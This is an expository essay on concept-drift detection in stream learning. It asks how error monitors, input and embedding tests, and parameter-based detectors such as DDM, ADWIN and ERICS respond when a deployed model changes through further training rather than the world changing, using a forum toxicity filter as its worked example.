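# Concept drift when the learner changes: what stream-learning methods can and cannot do for models whose own concepts shift

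## What concept-drift methods assume about the learner

Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and their correct labels. Schlimmer and Granger were already using the term in machine learning in 1986. A program learns a rule from past examples, and the rule becomes less accurate as the world changes. This happens in spam filters, credit scoring, news recommenders and industrial sensors. The field of stream learning, or streaming machine learning, developed to detect such changes and keep models current.

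Some early examples of concept drift involve the meanings of words. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat point out that mild weather means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa, and that Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of a fashionable haircut. They attribute these differences to a hidden context, a circumstance that determines what the concept covers but is missing from the model's inputs. Kubat had encountered the problem in a system that moved work away from overloaded computers. Its only inputs were the lengths of processor and disk queues, but what counted as "overloaded" also depended on the mix of jobs. When the mix changed, the correct answer for the same queue lengths changed too.

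In these cases the concept changes in the world and the learner has to follow. A model that keeps training after release can also change its own concept while the world stays the same. Whether stream-learning methods help with that depends on what they assume, and much of that is already in the definitions.

### Streams, concepts and two kinds of drift

A data stream is an ordered sequence of data with no fixed end. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) represents each item as a pair made up of a feature vector X, which describes the case, and a label y, the correct answer, which is unknown when the model has to predict. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) describes a supervised learner as facing two streams, one of cases awaiting a prediction and one of cases with their labels attached. The labeled stream has to lag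 by at least one step, because otherwise the learner would already have the answer it was meant to predict.

A process generates the pairs in the stream, and P_t(X,Y) is its probability distribution at time t. This literature calls that distribution the concept. The term can confuse newcomers, because "concept" suggests a category such as *cruel* or *overloaded*, and older machine learning did define a concept as the set of cases to which it applies. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) explain in *Characterizing Concept Drift* why the field abandoned that definition. If the set contains descriptions, two cases with the same description can never have different labels, though in practice they often do. If the set contains individual cases, most of them appear only once, so the sets from two different dates do not overlap and nobody can check whether the concept has changed. A probability distribution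 avoids both problems. Concept drift between times t and u means that P_t(X,Y) ≠ P_u(X,Y).

The distribution splits into two factors:

P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X) × P_t(Y|X)

P_t(X) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P_t(Y|X) describes how likely each label is to be correct for a given input. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) classify drift by whether P_t(X), P_t(Y|X) or both change.

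A change in P_t(Y|X) is real drift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a tax law amendment that changes which taxpayers count as compliant, even if the taxpayers change nothing. A change in P_t(X) that leaves P_t(Y|X) alone is virtual drift. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, illustrate the difference with a reader of real-estate news who is looking for an apartment. If the site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, articles on dwelling houses are still relevant, so the drift is virtual. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, those articles become irrelevant and articles on holiday homes become relevant, so the drift is real. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that virtual drift shows up in the inputs, whereas detecting real drift typically requires labeled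 data.

The word "virtual" has been used in several senses. Gama and colleagues trace it to work that Widmer and Kubat published in 1993, where it meant an apparent change caused by an incomplete description of the data rather than by a change in reality. Later authors used it, with several variations, for changes in P_t(X). Cossu and colleagues add the useful condition that every case seen so far must keep its old label, and they show that virtual drift can still harm a model. In what they call zoom-in drift, the stream concentrates on a region where the model had seen few examples and learned only a rough boundary, so the model needs an update even though the correct labels haven't changed.

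### A filter for cruel messages

For example, an online forum might use a model to flag cruel messages. Moderators review a sample of messages, and their verdicts serve as the correct labels. X is the message and Y is "cruel" or "not cruel".

The messages may change, as when a popular new game brings in a younger crowd with its own slang. P_t(X) then shifts, and the drift is virtual. The community's standard may also change. If members decide that mocking someone's spelling, which they had always tolerated, now counts as cruel, P_t(Y|X) shifts for those messages and the drift is real. Gama and colleagues discuss close parallels in spam filtering, where senders keep rewriting their e-mails and users change their minds about what counts as spam.

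Suppose instead that the forum's operator trains the model further on customer-service chats, and the model then lets through sarcastic pile-ons it used to flag. The same messages arrive in the same proportions, and the moderators judge them as before. P_t(X) and P_t(Y|X) are unchanged, and so is their product. By the classical definition, no concept drift has occurred, even though the model's concept of cruelty has changed.

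In P_t(X,Y), Y is the correct label, and the model's output does not appear. Read and Žliobaitė define a concept as "a real, but unobservable, process", which places it outside the learner. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) lists changes in the observed process, the environment, and the sensors that collect the data as possible causes of drift, but not changes in the model. We therefore need a separate term, learner drift, for a change in the model itself, whether or not the data have changed.

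The classical definition of concept drift leaves out changes in the learner. This is reasonable for someone maintaining a spam filter, who needs a term for what the filter has to keep up with. The omission starts to matter when the model itself needs monitoring.

### The parts of a model that can move

A neural network first computes a representation, the vector of internal activity for a given input, and a readout then turns that vector into an answer or a score. If f_t is the map from input to representation at time t and g_t is the readout, the whole model is h_t(x) = g_t(f_t(x)). In the cruelty filter, f_t might convert a message into a few thousand numbers and g_t might reduce those to a single score. Either part can change, and both can change in ways that cancel out, so that the filter flags exactly the same messages as before even though its internal activity is different.

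Continual learning trains a model over a sequence of tasks, or during use, without starting again from scratch. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of values that fine-tuning adjusts. They leave the original weight matrices frozen and train only a correction to each one, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 adjustable values instead of nearly 17 million.

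A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train on the model's representations to detect one property, such as whether the model represents a message as hostile. A judge is a language model that does the labeler's job, so on the forum it would replace the moderators.

### What stream learning takes for granted

Gama and colleagues describe the standard cycle in three steps. The current model predicts a label for a new input. Later, the true label arrives, and the system computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. The system may then use the labeled example to update the model. This cycle depends on four assumptions.

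**Input features keep their meaning.** Widmer and Kubat's programs describe each case by attributes and values, so "color = white and temperature = low" matches snow. Nothing the program learns can change what "white" means. Later stream learners used much the same kind of data. Read and Žliobaitė note that the field's concepts typically have few features, of the kind found in tables, unlike the word and image embeddings of deep learning, which are vectors that a network has learned to compute.

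Stream-learning researchers do recognize that features can degrade. Gama and colleagues give a slowly wearing sensor as a typical example of incremental drift, and they mention that the vocabulary of a text stream can grow until the feature space itself needs updating. But a sensor wears out for reasons unrelated to the learner. In a neural network, the readout takes its inputs from f_t, and training changes f_t, so the learner changes its own features.

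One could treat the representation as the input and apply the classical definition to P_t(f_t(X),Y). Learner drift would then often count as concept drift for the readout. This is mathematically valid, and it is a natural view for someone maintaining a probe. But this distribution can shift because the messages changed or because the network did, and the definition no longer distinguishes between these causes.

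**Labels come from outside the model.** In Widmer and Kubat's early work, the correct answer follows immediately after each prediction. Cossu and colleagues describe the same convention in current streaming research, where the label arrives before the next input. Real applications rarely work this way. Gama and colleagues describe an industrial boiler whose true fuel flow can't be measured directly, so engineers estimate it afterwards from historical data. They also describe classifiers of political tweets that use the emoticons people put in their own tweets as labels. Read and Žliobaitė argue that fast, automatic and fully reliable labels exist only in forecasting, where the outcome can be observed later.

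Researchers have relaxed their assumptions about when labels arrive and how many there are, but they still assume that labels come from outside the model. Forum moderators meet this requirement as long as they judge messages without relying on the filter's scores. Their labels provide a weaker check than the temperature readings used to test a weather forecast, because no later measurement can settle whether a message was cruel. The moderators' standards may also drift.

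**The model changes only by a known update rule or a deliberate rebuild.** Read and Žliobaitė distinguish three kinds of learner. An online learner updates at every step, an incremental learner may update at any time with any number of examples, and a batch learner stays fixed until a newly trained model replaces it. Rebuilding is common. Lu and colleagues describe a widely used scheme in which a warning triggers training of a new learner in the background, and a full alarm triggers the switch to it.

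Concept-drift methods allow the model to change, and incremental learners change all the time. Their changes can usually be traced back to the examples in a few readable steps. Widmer and Kubat's basic algorithm counts how many recent examples support each learned description. A new example can raise the count, an expiring one can lower it, and the algorithm drops the description when the count reaches zero. Anyone can therefore explain the program's current descriptions by pointing to particular examples.

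Fine-tuning also follows a known rule, but an engineer who can write down the gradient step exactly can still predict little about its result. Cossu and colleagues observe that representations in deep networks are usually entangled, which makes it hard to remove one piece of knowledge without affecting others. This entanglement is also why training on customer-service chats can change a model's verdict on sarcastic pile-ons, even when the training data contained none. In stream learning, by contrast, updates normally come from labeled examples of the task the system monitors.

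**The model's error therefore measures the world.** This follows from the other three. If features keep their meaning, labels are trustworthy and the model changes only in expected ways, then a sustained rise in error points to something outside. An extended version of Widmer and Kubat's program treats a sharp fall in accuracy as a sign of possible drift and discards a fifth of its stored examples in response. Much of the detection literature refines that inference. The reasoning is easy to see when the expected error is written out:

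error_t = Σ_x P_t(x) × P_t(Y ≠ h_t(x) | x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs, weighting the chance of a mistake on each by how often it occurs. If h_t is a fixed function, only the two factors of P_t(X,Y) can change the total, so a change in true error proves drift. If h_t is an incremental learner, inferring drift from a change in error is less certain but still reasonable, because updates on correctly labeled, current examples should lower the error on average. If h_t can change for unrelated reasons, we can no longer infer drift from a change in error.

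Some invented numbers show how badly. Out of every 1,000 messages on the forum, let 800 be ordinary, 150 insulting and 50 sarcastic. The moderators count insults and sarcasm as cruel. The filter catches all the insults and misses all the sarcasm, which makes 50 mistakes, or 5 percent. Each of the following changes, on its own, brings the figure to 15 percent:

| What changes | What happens | Mistakes per 1,000 |
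|---|---|---|
| The messages | Sarcastic messages rise from 50 to 150, ordinary ones fall to 700 | 150 missed |
| The standard | Moderators stop counting 100 of the insults, banter between friends, as cruel | 50 missed, 100 false alarms |
| The model | Further training makes the filter pass those same 100 insults, which moderators still call cruel | 150 missed |

An error monitor shows the same rise in every row. Counting misses and false alarms separately would help here, but only because the moderators became more lenient. If they had become stricter, the extra mistakes would also have been misses.

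Researchers in the field have criticized the reliance on error. Read and Žliobaitė point out that drift need not raise the error rate and may lower it. Hinder and colleagues call the connection between model loss and real drift "rather vague" and dependent on the type of model. They are mostly concerned that the world can change without the error revealing it. Learner drift adds the converse case, in which the error changes but the world does not. Gama and colleagues allow for something similar when they list a small deficiency of the model, along with noise and drift, as a possible cause of a mild rise in error.

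A wrong diagnosis may not matter much while trusted labels keep coming. Retraining on the moderators' recent verdicts would repair the filter in all three rows of the table, whatever the cause. The main drawback would be waste, since a method that assumes the world has changed throws out old examples, and those examples are still correct if the change was in the model. This tolerance for misdiagnosis is a strength of the streaming approach, but it depends entirely on a supply of outside labels.

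### Adapting fast and keeping the old

Continual learning deals with neural networks that change as they train, but its aim differs from that of streaming machine learning. The guide by Cossu and colleagues is largely about this difference. A streaming system tries to do well on the current concept as soon as possible after a change. It usually sees each example once, works with limited memory, and has to be ready to predict at any moment. Losing old knowledge is acceptable, and the system can relearn an old concept if it returns. Researchers score the system by testing it on each new example before training it on that example.

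Continual learning research focuses mainly on preventing catastrophic forgetting, the rapid loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In a typical experiment, a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on up to 9. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the earlier digits drops almost to zero. One remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Other methods penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or give each task its own part of the network.

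These remedies assume that the old answers are still right. Cossu and colleagues write that continual learning typically allows only for virtual drift, and Ashrafee et al. (2026) make the same criticism in *Holistic Continual Learning Under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. If the forum has tightened its standard on mocking people's spelling, replaying last year's verdicts trains the filter on last year's standard. Ashrafee et al. instead remove outdated examples of the affected classes from the replay store and add a few current ones. On image benchmarks, this matched full retraining with far fewer labels and far less computation, but someone still has to label the current examples.

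Within its assumption, continual learning measures learner drift. The usual score, backward transfer, is a network's accuracy on an old task after later training minus its accuracy just after learning that task. The test examples and their labels are the same both times, so apart from randomness in the testing, any difference must come from the network. Applying this method to the cruelty filter would mean keeping a set of messages with the moderators' original verdicts and testing every new version of the filter on them. A drop in accuracy would show that the filter agrees with those verdicts less often than it did, but not whether the community still agrees with them.

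## How drift detectors react when the model itself changes

A drift detector monitors a stream and raises an alarm when it finds evidence that the distribution has changed. Some detectors use the model's mistakes as evidence, others use the inputs, and a few use the model's parameters. The forum's cruelty filter can again illustrate how each reacts to learner drift. Further training on customer-service chats makes the filter worse, while the messages and the moderators stay the same.

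### Error monitors

Monitors of the error rate form the largest family in the survey by Lu and colleagues. One of the most cited is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It needs only two running numbers. After i predictions, p_i is the share that were wrong, and its standard deviation is

s_i = sqrt(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

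DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It warns when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 × s_min and declares drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3 × s_min.

Suppose the filter has made 50 mistakes in its first 1,000 messages, and this is its best point so far. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is about 0.0069, which puts the warning level near 0.064 and the drift level near 0.071. The current value of p_i + s_i is 0.057. The operator then installs the update, the filter starts passing insults it used to catch, and its error on new messages jumps from 5 to 15 percent. If the mistakes arrive evenly, the warning comes about 75 messages after the update and the drift alarm about 160 messages after it. A longer history delays the alarm, because p_i averages over every prediction since the start. After 100,000 messages at 5 percent error, the same update would take about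 1,400 messages to set off the alarm.

The case for treating this alarm as drift comes from learning theory, which predicts that a learner's error should fall as it gets more examples while the distribution stays the same. Gama, Medas and colleagues therefore take a significant rise in error as a sign that the distribution has changed. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, start from the same premise for a detector that gives recent predictions more weight. But the theory assumes that training examples and test cases come from the same distribution. Customer-service chats come from a different distribution, so the theory gives no reason to expect that training on them will lower the filter's error on the forum.

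The original experiments could not have exposed this, because in every run the learner trained only on the stream under test. The eight artificial streams each moved from one labeling rule to another at known points, in several cases by simply reversing the labels. DDM did well on many of them, and on one it cut a neural network's final error from 0.489 to 0.019. It never signaled drift on census data from a single point in time, where the concept should be stable.

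Researchers also report alarms caused by the learner in later comparisons, but treat them as a nuisance. In *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*, Haug and Kasneci (2020) ran seven detectors on nine data sets and found that most fired early on. They attributed these alarms to the model's initial training and ignored all alarms in the first 80 batches. That is sensible if the model settles down afterwards, but a model that gets new training every few weeks doesn't have a single warm-up period to exclude.

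ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids DDM's long memory. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007, and many later methods build on it. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and tries the possible ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part. For parts of n_0 and n_1 results, with n = n_0 + n_1, the basic threshold is

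ε_cut = sqrt( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

The user chooses δ, which limits the rate of false alarms. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 messages in each part, the threshold is about 0.08, so a jump from 5 to 15 percent leads to a cut. (A second version of the threshold uses the observed variance and is tighter when mistakes are rare.)

ADWIN therefore also treats the bad update as drift. Because it tests the absolute difference in error rate, it treats a good update as drift too. With 10,000 messages in each part of the window, the threshold falls to about 0.038, and a drop in error from 5 percent to 1 percent would exceed it. DDM would not signal drift in that case and would lower its stored minimum.

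In some current production monitors, a flagged change may come from either the model that judges the outputs or the system that produces them. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the retailer Target in which a judge, OpenAI's o3 model, scores how well recommended products fit. The system keeps a history of scores and alert rates and flags sudden or gradual changes "in the judge or upstream production system". In the paper's benchmark, a new prompt for o3 reduced the share of product pairs it flagged from 24.1 to 20.3 percent, on almost exactly the same pairs. In an alert-rate history, this change in the judge would look like better recommendations.

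### Tests on inputs and on embeddings

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. To detect drift, it compares an older window of the stream with a recent one. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Neighbor-Searching Discrepancy-based Drift Detection Scheme for Learning Evolving Data* that such tests need neither labels nor a classifier, and that some can locate the region that changed. The main weakness of these tests is that they cannot separate real drift from virtual drift.

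If the operator runs the test on raw features, such as word counts in the messages, the calculation doesn't involve the filter, so a bad update cannot set off an alarm. The lack of an alarm correctly reflects the forum, but the operator gets no warning that the filter has started to let insults through.

Many of these tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, so raw features are often a poor basis for them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared tests on raw pixels with tests on several compressed representations. They used two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and simulated shifts by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. One test was maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between the two samples' averages after a kernel function has mapped the samples into another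 space. Another was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They ran it separately on each of the K dimensions and required a p-value below 0.05/K to allow for the number of tests.

The best results overall came from Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the class probabilities that a trained classifier produced for each image. With 1,000 samples, their detection accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the same tests on raw pixels. Rabanser and colleagues call this good news for practitioners because a classifier already in use can also serve as a shift detector.

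That convenience is also the problem for the cruelty filter, because the method relies on a fixed function. If two sets of inputs have the same distribution, they still have the same distribution after passing through any fixed function f, so a difference in f(X) is evidence of a difference in X. Rabanser and colleagues fit each representation once, on training data, and then keep it fixed. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) has a similar design, in which old and new data pass through the same trained network without updating its weights.

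A monitoring system may well store last month's embeddings instead of the messages themselves, since embeddings take less work to compare. After a model update, the test compares f_old(X) with f_new(X), which usually differ even if the forum hasn't changed. For example, if the update rotates every embedding by the same angle and rotates the readout to match, the filter flags the same messages as before, with the same scores. Given enough messages, a test on the embeddings will still almost certainly signal drift.

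*Drift-Adapter* (2025) measures an extreme case of this mismatch, in search rather than drift detection. It simulates a system that has stored one million news items as vectors from an old embedding model and then, with the items unchanged, receives queries from a new model. Without any correction, recall was 21.3% of what it would be if all the items were embedded again with the new model. The old model averaged simple word vectors and the new one was a transformer, so an ordinary round of fine-tuning should reduce recall much less.

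A straightforward remedy is to keep the old messages and run them through the new filter before testing. Both samples then pass through the same function, so an alarm is again evidence about the forum. The operator has to pay for storage and computation, and may need permission to keep people's messages. The new filter also changes the test's sensitivity. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a representation maps many inputs to the same output, so it can hide some shifts. If the update makes the filter represent sarcastic pile-ons and friendly jokes alike, the test may no longer detect that pile-ons are replacing jokes.

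Testing the filter's final verdicts has a different weakness, which is that changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Of every 1,000 messages, the old filter flags 150, all of them insults. If the updated filter passes 100 of these, it flags only 50. A chi-squared test on the two counts gives a value of about 56, far above the 5 percent cutoff of 3.84, so the test signals drift. But if the update also makes the filter flag 100 ordinary messages, the total returns to 150 and the chi-squared value is zero, even though the filter is now wrong on 25 percent of messages, including the 50 sarcastic ones it always missed.

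### Detectors that monitor the parameters

Haug and Kasneci's detector, ERICS, uses the model's parameters as evidence of drift. They reason that the parameters of a constantly updated model hold its latest information about the current concept, so a change in the concept should change the parameters. Their main example is a simple probit classifier with one weight per input feature. Each weight has a normal distribution, whose mean is the current estimate and whose variance represents the uncertainty.

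After each batch, ERICS compares the new distribution of the weights with the previous one. It adds the change in entropy, which measures uncertainty, to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. It averages the absolute value of this sum over the last M batches and declares drift if the average has risen by more than a threshold over the last W batches.

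For a single weight whose uncertainty σ stays the same, the entropy term is zero and the divergence is

(μ_new − μ_old)² / (2σ²)

If σ is 0.1 and an update moves the weight from 0.8 to 0.5, the result is 4.5. This calculation uses neither the messages nor the moderator's verdicts. The derivation starts from the marginal likelihood, which depends on inputs and labels, but Haug and Kasneci drop the part that contains the data before they reach the final formula. An abrupt update that moves the weights enough will therefore set off ERICS, whatever caused the update.

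In the intended setting, it is reasonable to infer drift from large weight changes. When gradient descent trains on a stable concept, the weights settle near an optimum and change little. If they then start to move a lot, the optimum has probably moved too. On data with artificial drifts, ERICS had the shortest average detection delay of the seven detectors, at about 28 batches against 29 for the next best and 162 for DDM. But training on customer-service chats also moves the optimum, even if nothing about the forum changes, because it changes what the training process rewards.

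ERICS can also miss learner drift. Its alarm depends on the model changing faster than before, since the sum in its alarm rule reduces to the current average minus the average W batches ago. If the model's weights drift at a steady speed, that difference is about zero, however much they have changed in total. Haug and Kasneci also acknowledge that concept drift may go unnoticed if the parameters don't change. For example, if the operator froze the filter, the community could reverse its idea of cruelty without triggering an alarm.

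Drift is also harder to detect in neural networks because different parameter values can produce the same function. In a low-rank adapter, for example, doubling every entry of one narrow matrix and halving every entry of the other leaves their product unchanged. The model behaves exactly as before, but a detector that tracked the two matrices separately would register a large change.

### What the responses do to a faulty model

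Stream-learning systems respond to drift by discarding old data, changing the weights in an ensemble, or retraining. These responses are all designed for a model that has become outdated, but some of them still help if the model has become faulty instead.

**Shrinking the window.** DDM trains a replacement using only the examples between the warning and the alarm. In the earlier calculation, that is about 85 messages, which at the forum's usual rates would include about 13 insults and 4 sarcastic messages. This can be enough for the artificial streams in the original tests, some of which had only two relevant features, but it is very little for a filter that has to handle ordinary language.

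ADWIN also shortens its window after an alarm, leaving mostly results from the damaged filter. If the error rate stays at 15 percent, the two halves of the window no longer differ, so there may not be a second alarm even if nobody acts on the first. ERICS also becomes less sensitive after an alarm, but only temporarily. It raises its threshold to the size of the change it has just found, then gradually lowers it again.

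**Reweighting an ensemble.** An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Adaptive ensembles can give more weight to members that did well on recent labeled examples, and can add new members for a new concept. Suppose the forum has three separately trained filters and only one receives the bad update. That filter's weight falls, the other two decide most cases, and users may notice nothing. Reweighting helps here even though it was designed for changes in the data rather than in the filter.

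This works because two of the three filters were untouched. If all three are readouts on the same neural network, an update to the network can damage them all at once, leaving no undamaged filter to take over. Operators of large models will probably use a shared network, since running three separate ones is expensive. They could add a new readout and train it on recent verdicts, which should help as long as the network still represents cruel and harmless messages differently.

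Retraining on the moderators' verdicts repairs the filter, but if the training process still includes the customer-service chats, the next version is likely to have the same problem.

Retraining can also cause the next alarm. A test that uses stored embeddings fires after an update, which triggers retraining. The retrained model then produces embeddings that differ from the stored ones, so the test fires again. Unless the system recomputes its reference embeddings after each update, this can continue indefinitely on a forum whose posts aren't changing. False alarms already cause problems in ordinary stream learning. Pesaranghader and colleagues mention the extra computation, and Gu and colleagues warn that frequent unnecessary updates can make a model generalize worse. In Haug and Kasneci's comparison, DDM fired at almost every step on four of the data sets.

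The simplest repair for a bad update is to go back to the previous version. A detector designed on the assumption that the world has changed gives no reason to try this, because a model of the old world should be out of date. But some stream-learning methods handle recurring concepts, such as seasonal ones, and Lu and colleagues describe the aim of these methods as quickly finding the past concept that best matches the present. If the forum had kept its old filters, searching them for the best fit to recent verdicts would turn up the version from before the update. The filter would then work again, even though the operator might wrongly conclude that an old standard of cruelty had returned.

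### Outside labels and self-made labels

All of these repairs depend on the moderators, and so does the error monitors' alarm. The monitors do raise an alarm when the model changes, but the usual diagnosis of the cause is wrong.

Now suppose the forum lets its moderators go and uses the filter's own verdicts as labels. At time t, the label for a message x is h_t(x), and so is the prediction. The measured error is

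P(h_t(x) ≠ h_t(x)) = 0

When the model changes, its predictions and the labels change together, so the error rate does not rise and neither DDM nor ADWIN detects the change. This is true whether the filter is good, is damaged, or passes everything.

Taking the labels from the previous version of the filter is only a little better. If each update changes the verdict on 1 percent of messages, the monitor shows 1 percent disagreement after every update. After 20 updates, though, as many as 20 percent of the verdicts could differ from the original ones. DDM and ADWIN compare the error rate with its own past, so a constant 1 percent looks stable.

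Tests on the raw messages wouldn't raise an alarm either. A test on stored embeddings probably would, just as it would after a harmless update, so the operator couldn't tell from the alarm whether anything was wrong.

Test-time adaptation methods update a deployed classifier on batches of unlabeled inputs, for example by training it on its own predicted labels or by making its predictions more confident. This often helps when the inputs have shifted. But Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) report in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that researchers have documented cases in which the model's accuracy fell to near zero, often silently. Earlier monitors with strong statistical guarantees either needed true labels during use or did not allow for a model that adapts.

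Schirmer and colleagues built a monitor that avoids both limitations. It compares the running error of the adapted models with the original model's error before deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the running error exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a set tolerance, and the bounds stay valid under continuous checking. The monitor replaces the missing labels with the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. Under an assumption about how well uncertainty tracks mistakes, the error must have grown if the share of inputs with high uncertainty grows well beyond what the original model's performance would explain.

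A fixed cutoff for "high uncertainty" would be risky here because training a model to be confident lowers its uncertainty whether or not its answers improve. Schirmer and colleagues choose a new cutoff after every update. They run the adapted model on stored labeled examples and find the uncertainty level that best separates its mistakes from its correct answers. In their experiments, the monitor reliably detected excessive error without raising false alarms across several data sets, kinds of shift and adaptation methods. An alarm can mean either a harmful change in the inputs or a collapse of the model, and the advice in both cases is to take the model offline and retrain it.

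The guarantee therefore still depends on outside labels, though on a stored set instead of a continuing supply. It also holds only if uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones on new inputs, which nobody can check directly without labels for those inputs.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a classifier's uncertainty failing to reveal its errors. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. The probability that it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from about 85 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72 percent of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8. Random noise often pushes a score to the wrong side of the decision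 boundary without bringing it any closer to that boundary, so confidence can stay high.

The paper attributes this to a shift of about 1 degree, but its formula for random noise implies roughly 30 degrees, because noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to a vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding. The paper also cautions that real updates may behave differently from added noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small updates break classifiers, but it shows that a classifier can stay confident when its accuracy is no better than chance. A stored set of labeled comments would have exposed the failure immediately, because the classifier would have got about half of them wrong.

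## Telling a changed model from a changed world

The usual score in stream learning is test-then-train error. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, write its running total as a sum in which the model from time t − 1 is tested on the data from time t. Any two points on the error curve therefore differ in both model and data, so the curve alone can't show which of them changed the error.

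### Crossing the models with the data

To separate the two, someone has to run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data. Suppose the forum's operator does this with last year's and this year's filters, and with labeled messages from both years:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 9% |
| New model | 8% | 6% |

The error curve contains only the 5 and the 6, a rise of one point. Let M0 and M1 be the old and new models, D0 and D1 the old and new data, and E the error. Then

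E(M1,D1) − E(M0,D0) = [E(M0,D1) − E(M0,D0)] + [E(M1,D1) − E(M0,D1)]

The first bracket is the world term, +4, and the second is the learner term, −3. On this account, the forum became harder to moderate and the update helped. If we instead change the model first and the data second, the learner term is 8 − 5 = +3 and the world term is 6 − 8 = −2. In this case, the update did damage and the forum became easier to moderate. Both calculations are correct and add up to +1, but the order of the changes determines whether the increase is attributed to the world or to the learner.

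The disagreement comes from an interaction between model and data. The update changes the error by −3 on the new data and by +3 on the old, and the difference, −6, is the interaction. Starting from the old model on the old data, the total change in error is 4 (world) + 3 (learner) − 6 (interaction) = 1. Anyone who reports a world term and a learner term should also report the interaction, or else report all four error rates.

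Averaging over the two orders gives a single answer but hides the difference between them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses such averages, called Shapley values, to divide a change in a model's performance among several shifts in the data. If the model counted as another factor, the forum's averages would be +1 for the world and 0 for the learner. A reader would hardly guess from the zero that replacing the filter moves the error by three points on either set of messages.

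Real comparisons can come out either way. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) crosses fraud detectors with successive time windows and scores them by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught. Between the first and fourth windows, the original detector fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and one retrained on the third window fell from 0.30 to 0.22. The world term is therefore −0.07 or −0.08 and the learner term +0.03 or +0.02, depending on the order. The signs agree, so it is fair to say that fraud became harder to detect and that retraining helped. (Fraud also became rarer over the period, which may explain part of the fall.)

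Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, found a much larger interaction. They trained book recommenders on one year of Goodreads reviews, retrained them with a second year added, and tested both versions on both years. The score was the share of users whose held-out book appeared among 20 recommendations. Retraining a matrix-factorization model lowered its score by 0.011 on the first year and raised it by 0.283 on the second. The researchers created much of this gap by giving half the second year's books new identifiers that the old model had never seen.

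### What a rise in test-then-train error proves

People usually watch the error curve to decide when to retrain. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) worked out when relying on it for this decision is justified. For two time windows, they ask whether the correct labels changed, whether retraining would help, and whether the error rose.

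In a restricted setting, real drift has provably occurred if and only if, for some pair of windows, no single model comes close to the best achievable loss in both. The proof assumes binary labels, models that output probabilities and are scored by squared error, and a model class flexible enough to approximate any continuous function.

Less flexible models may need replacing even without real drift. Suppose the label is positive when two features have the same sign. If the first feature is always negative in one window and always positive in the next, a linear classifier has to reverse how it uses the second feature, even though the labeling rule hasn't changed.

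Another theorem is that a model trained on the first window does worse on the second if and only if training on the second window would produce a better model there. In the forum's table, the rise from 5 to 9 along the top row goes with the improvement from 9 to 6 down the right-hand column. The theorem requires that the best achievable loss be the same in both windows and that the learner be consistent, which means that with enough data from a window it gets as close as one likes to the best loss there.

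The first assumption fails if the problem becomes noisier or cleaner. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a classifier is always right until a third of the labels start to flip at random. Its error rises from 0 to 1/3, but it is still the best classifier available, so retraining gains nothing. In another, two of four equally common cases have identical inputs and opposite labels, and the best classifier gets one of the four wrong. The inputs of those two cases then become distinguishable. The old classifier still gets one case wrong, so its error stays at 1/4 although a perfect classifier now exists. (The paper prints 1/2 for this error, but its own four cases give 1/4.)

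The second assumption, consistency, matters more for learner drift, because training on customer-service chats may not satisfy it for forum messages. Hinder and colleagues construct cases showing that, without consistency, the best model can change without retraining bringing any gain, and retraining can help even when the best models stay the same. Their theorem also assumes that the trained model stays fixed while the data change, whereas on a test-then-train curve the model keeps changing too.

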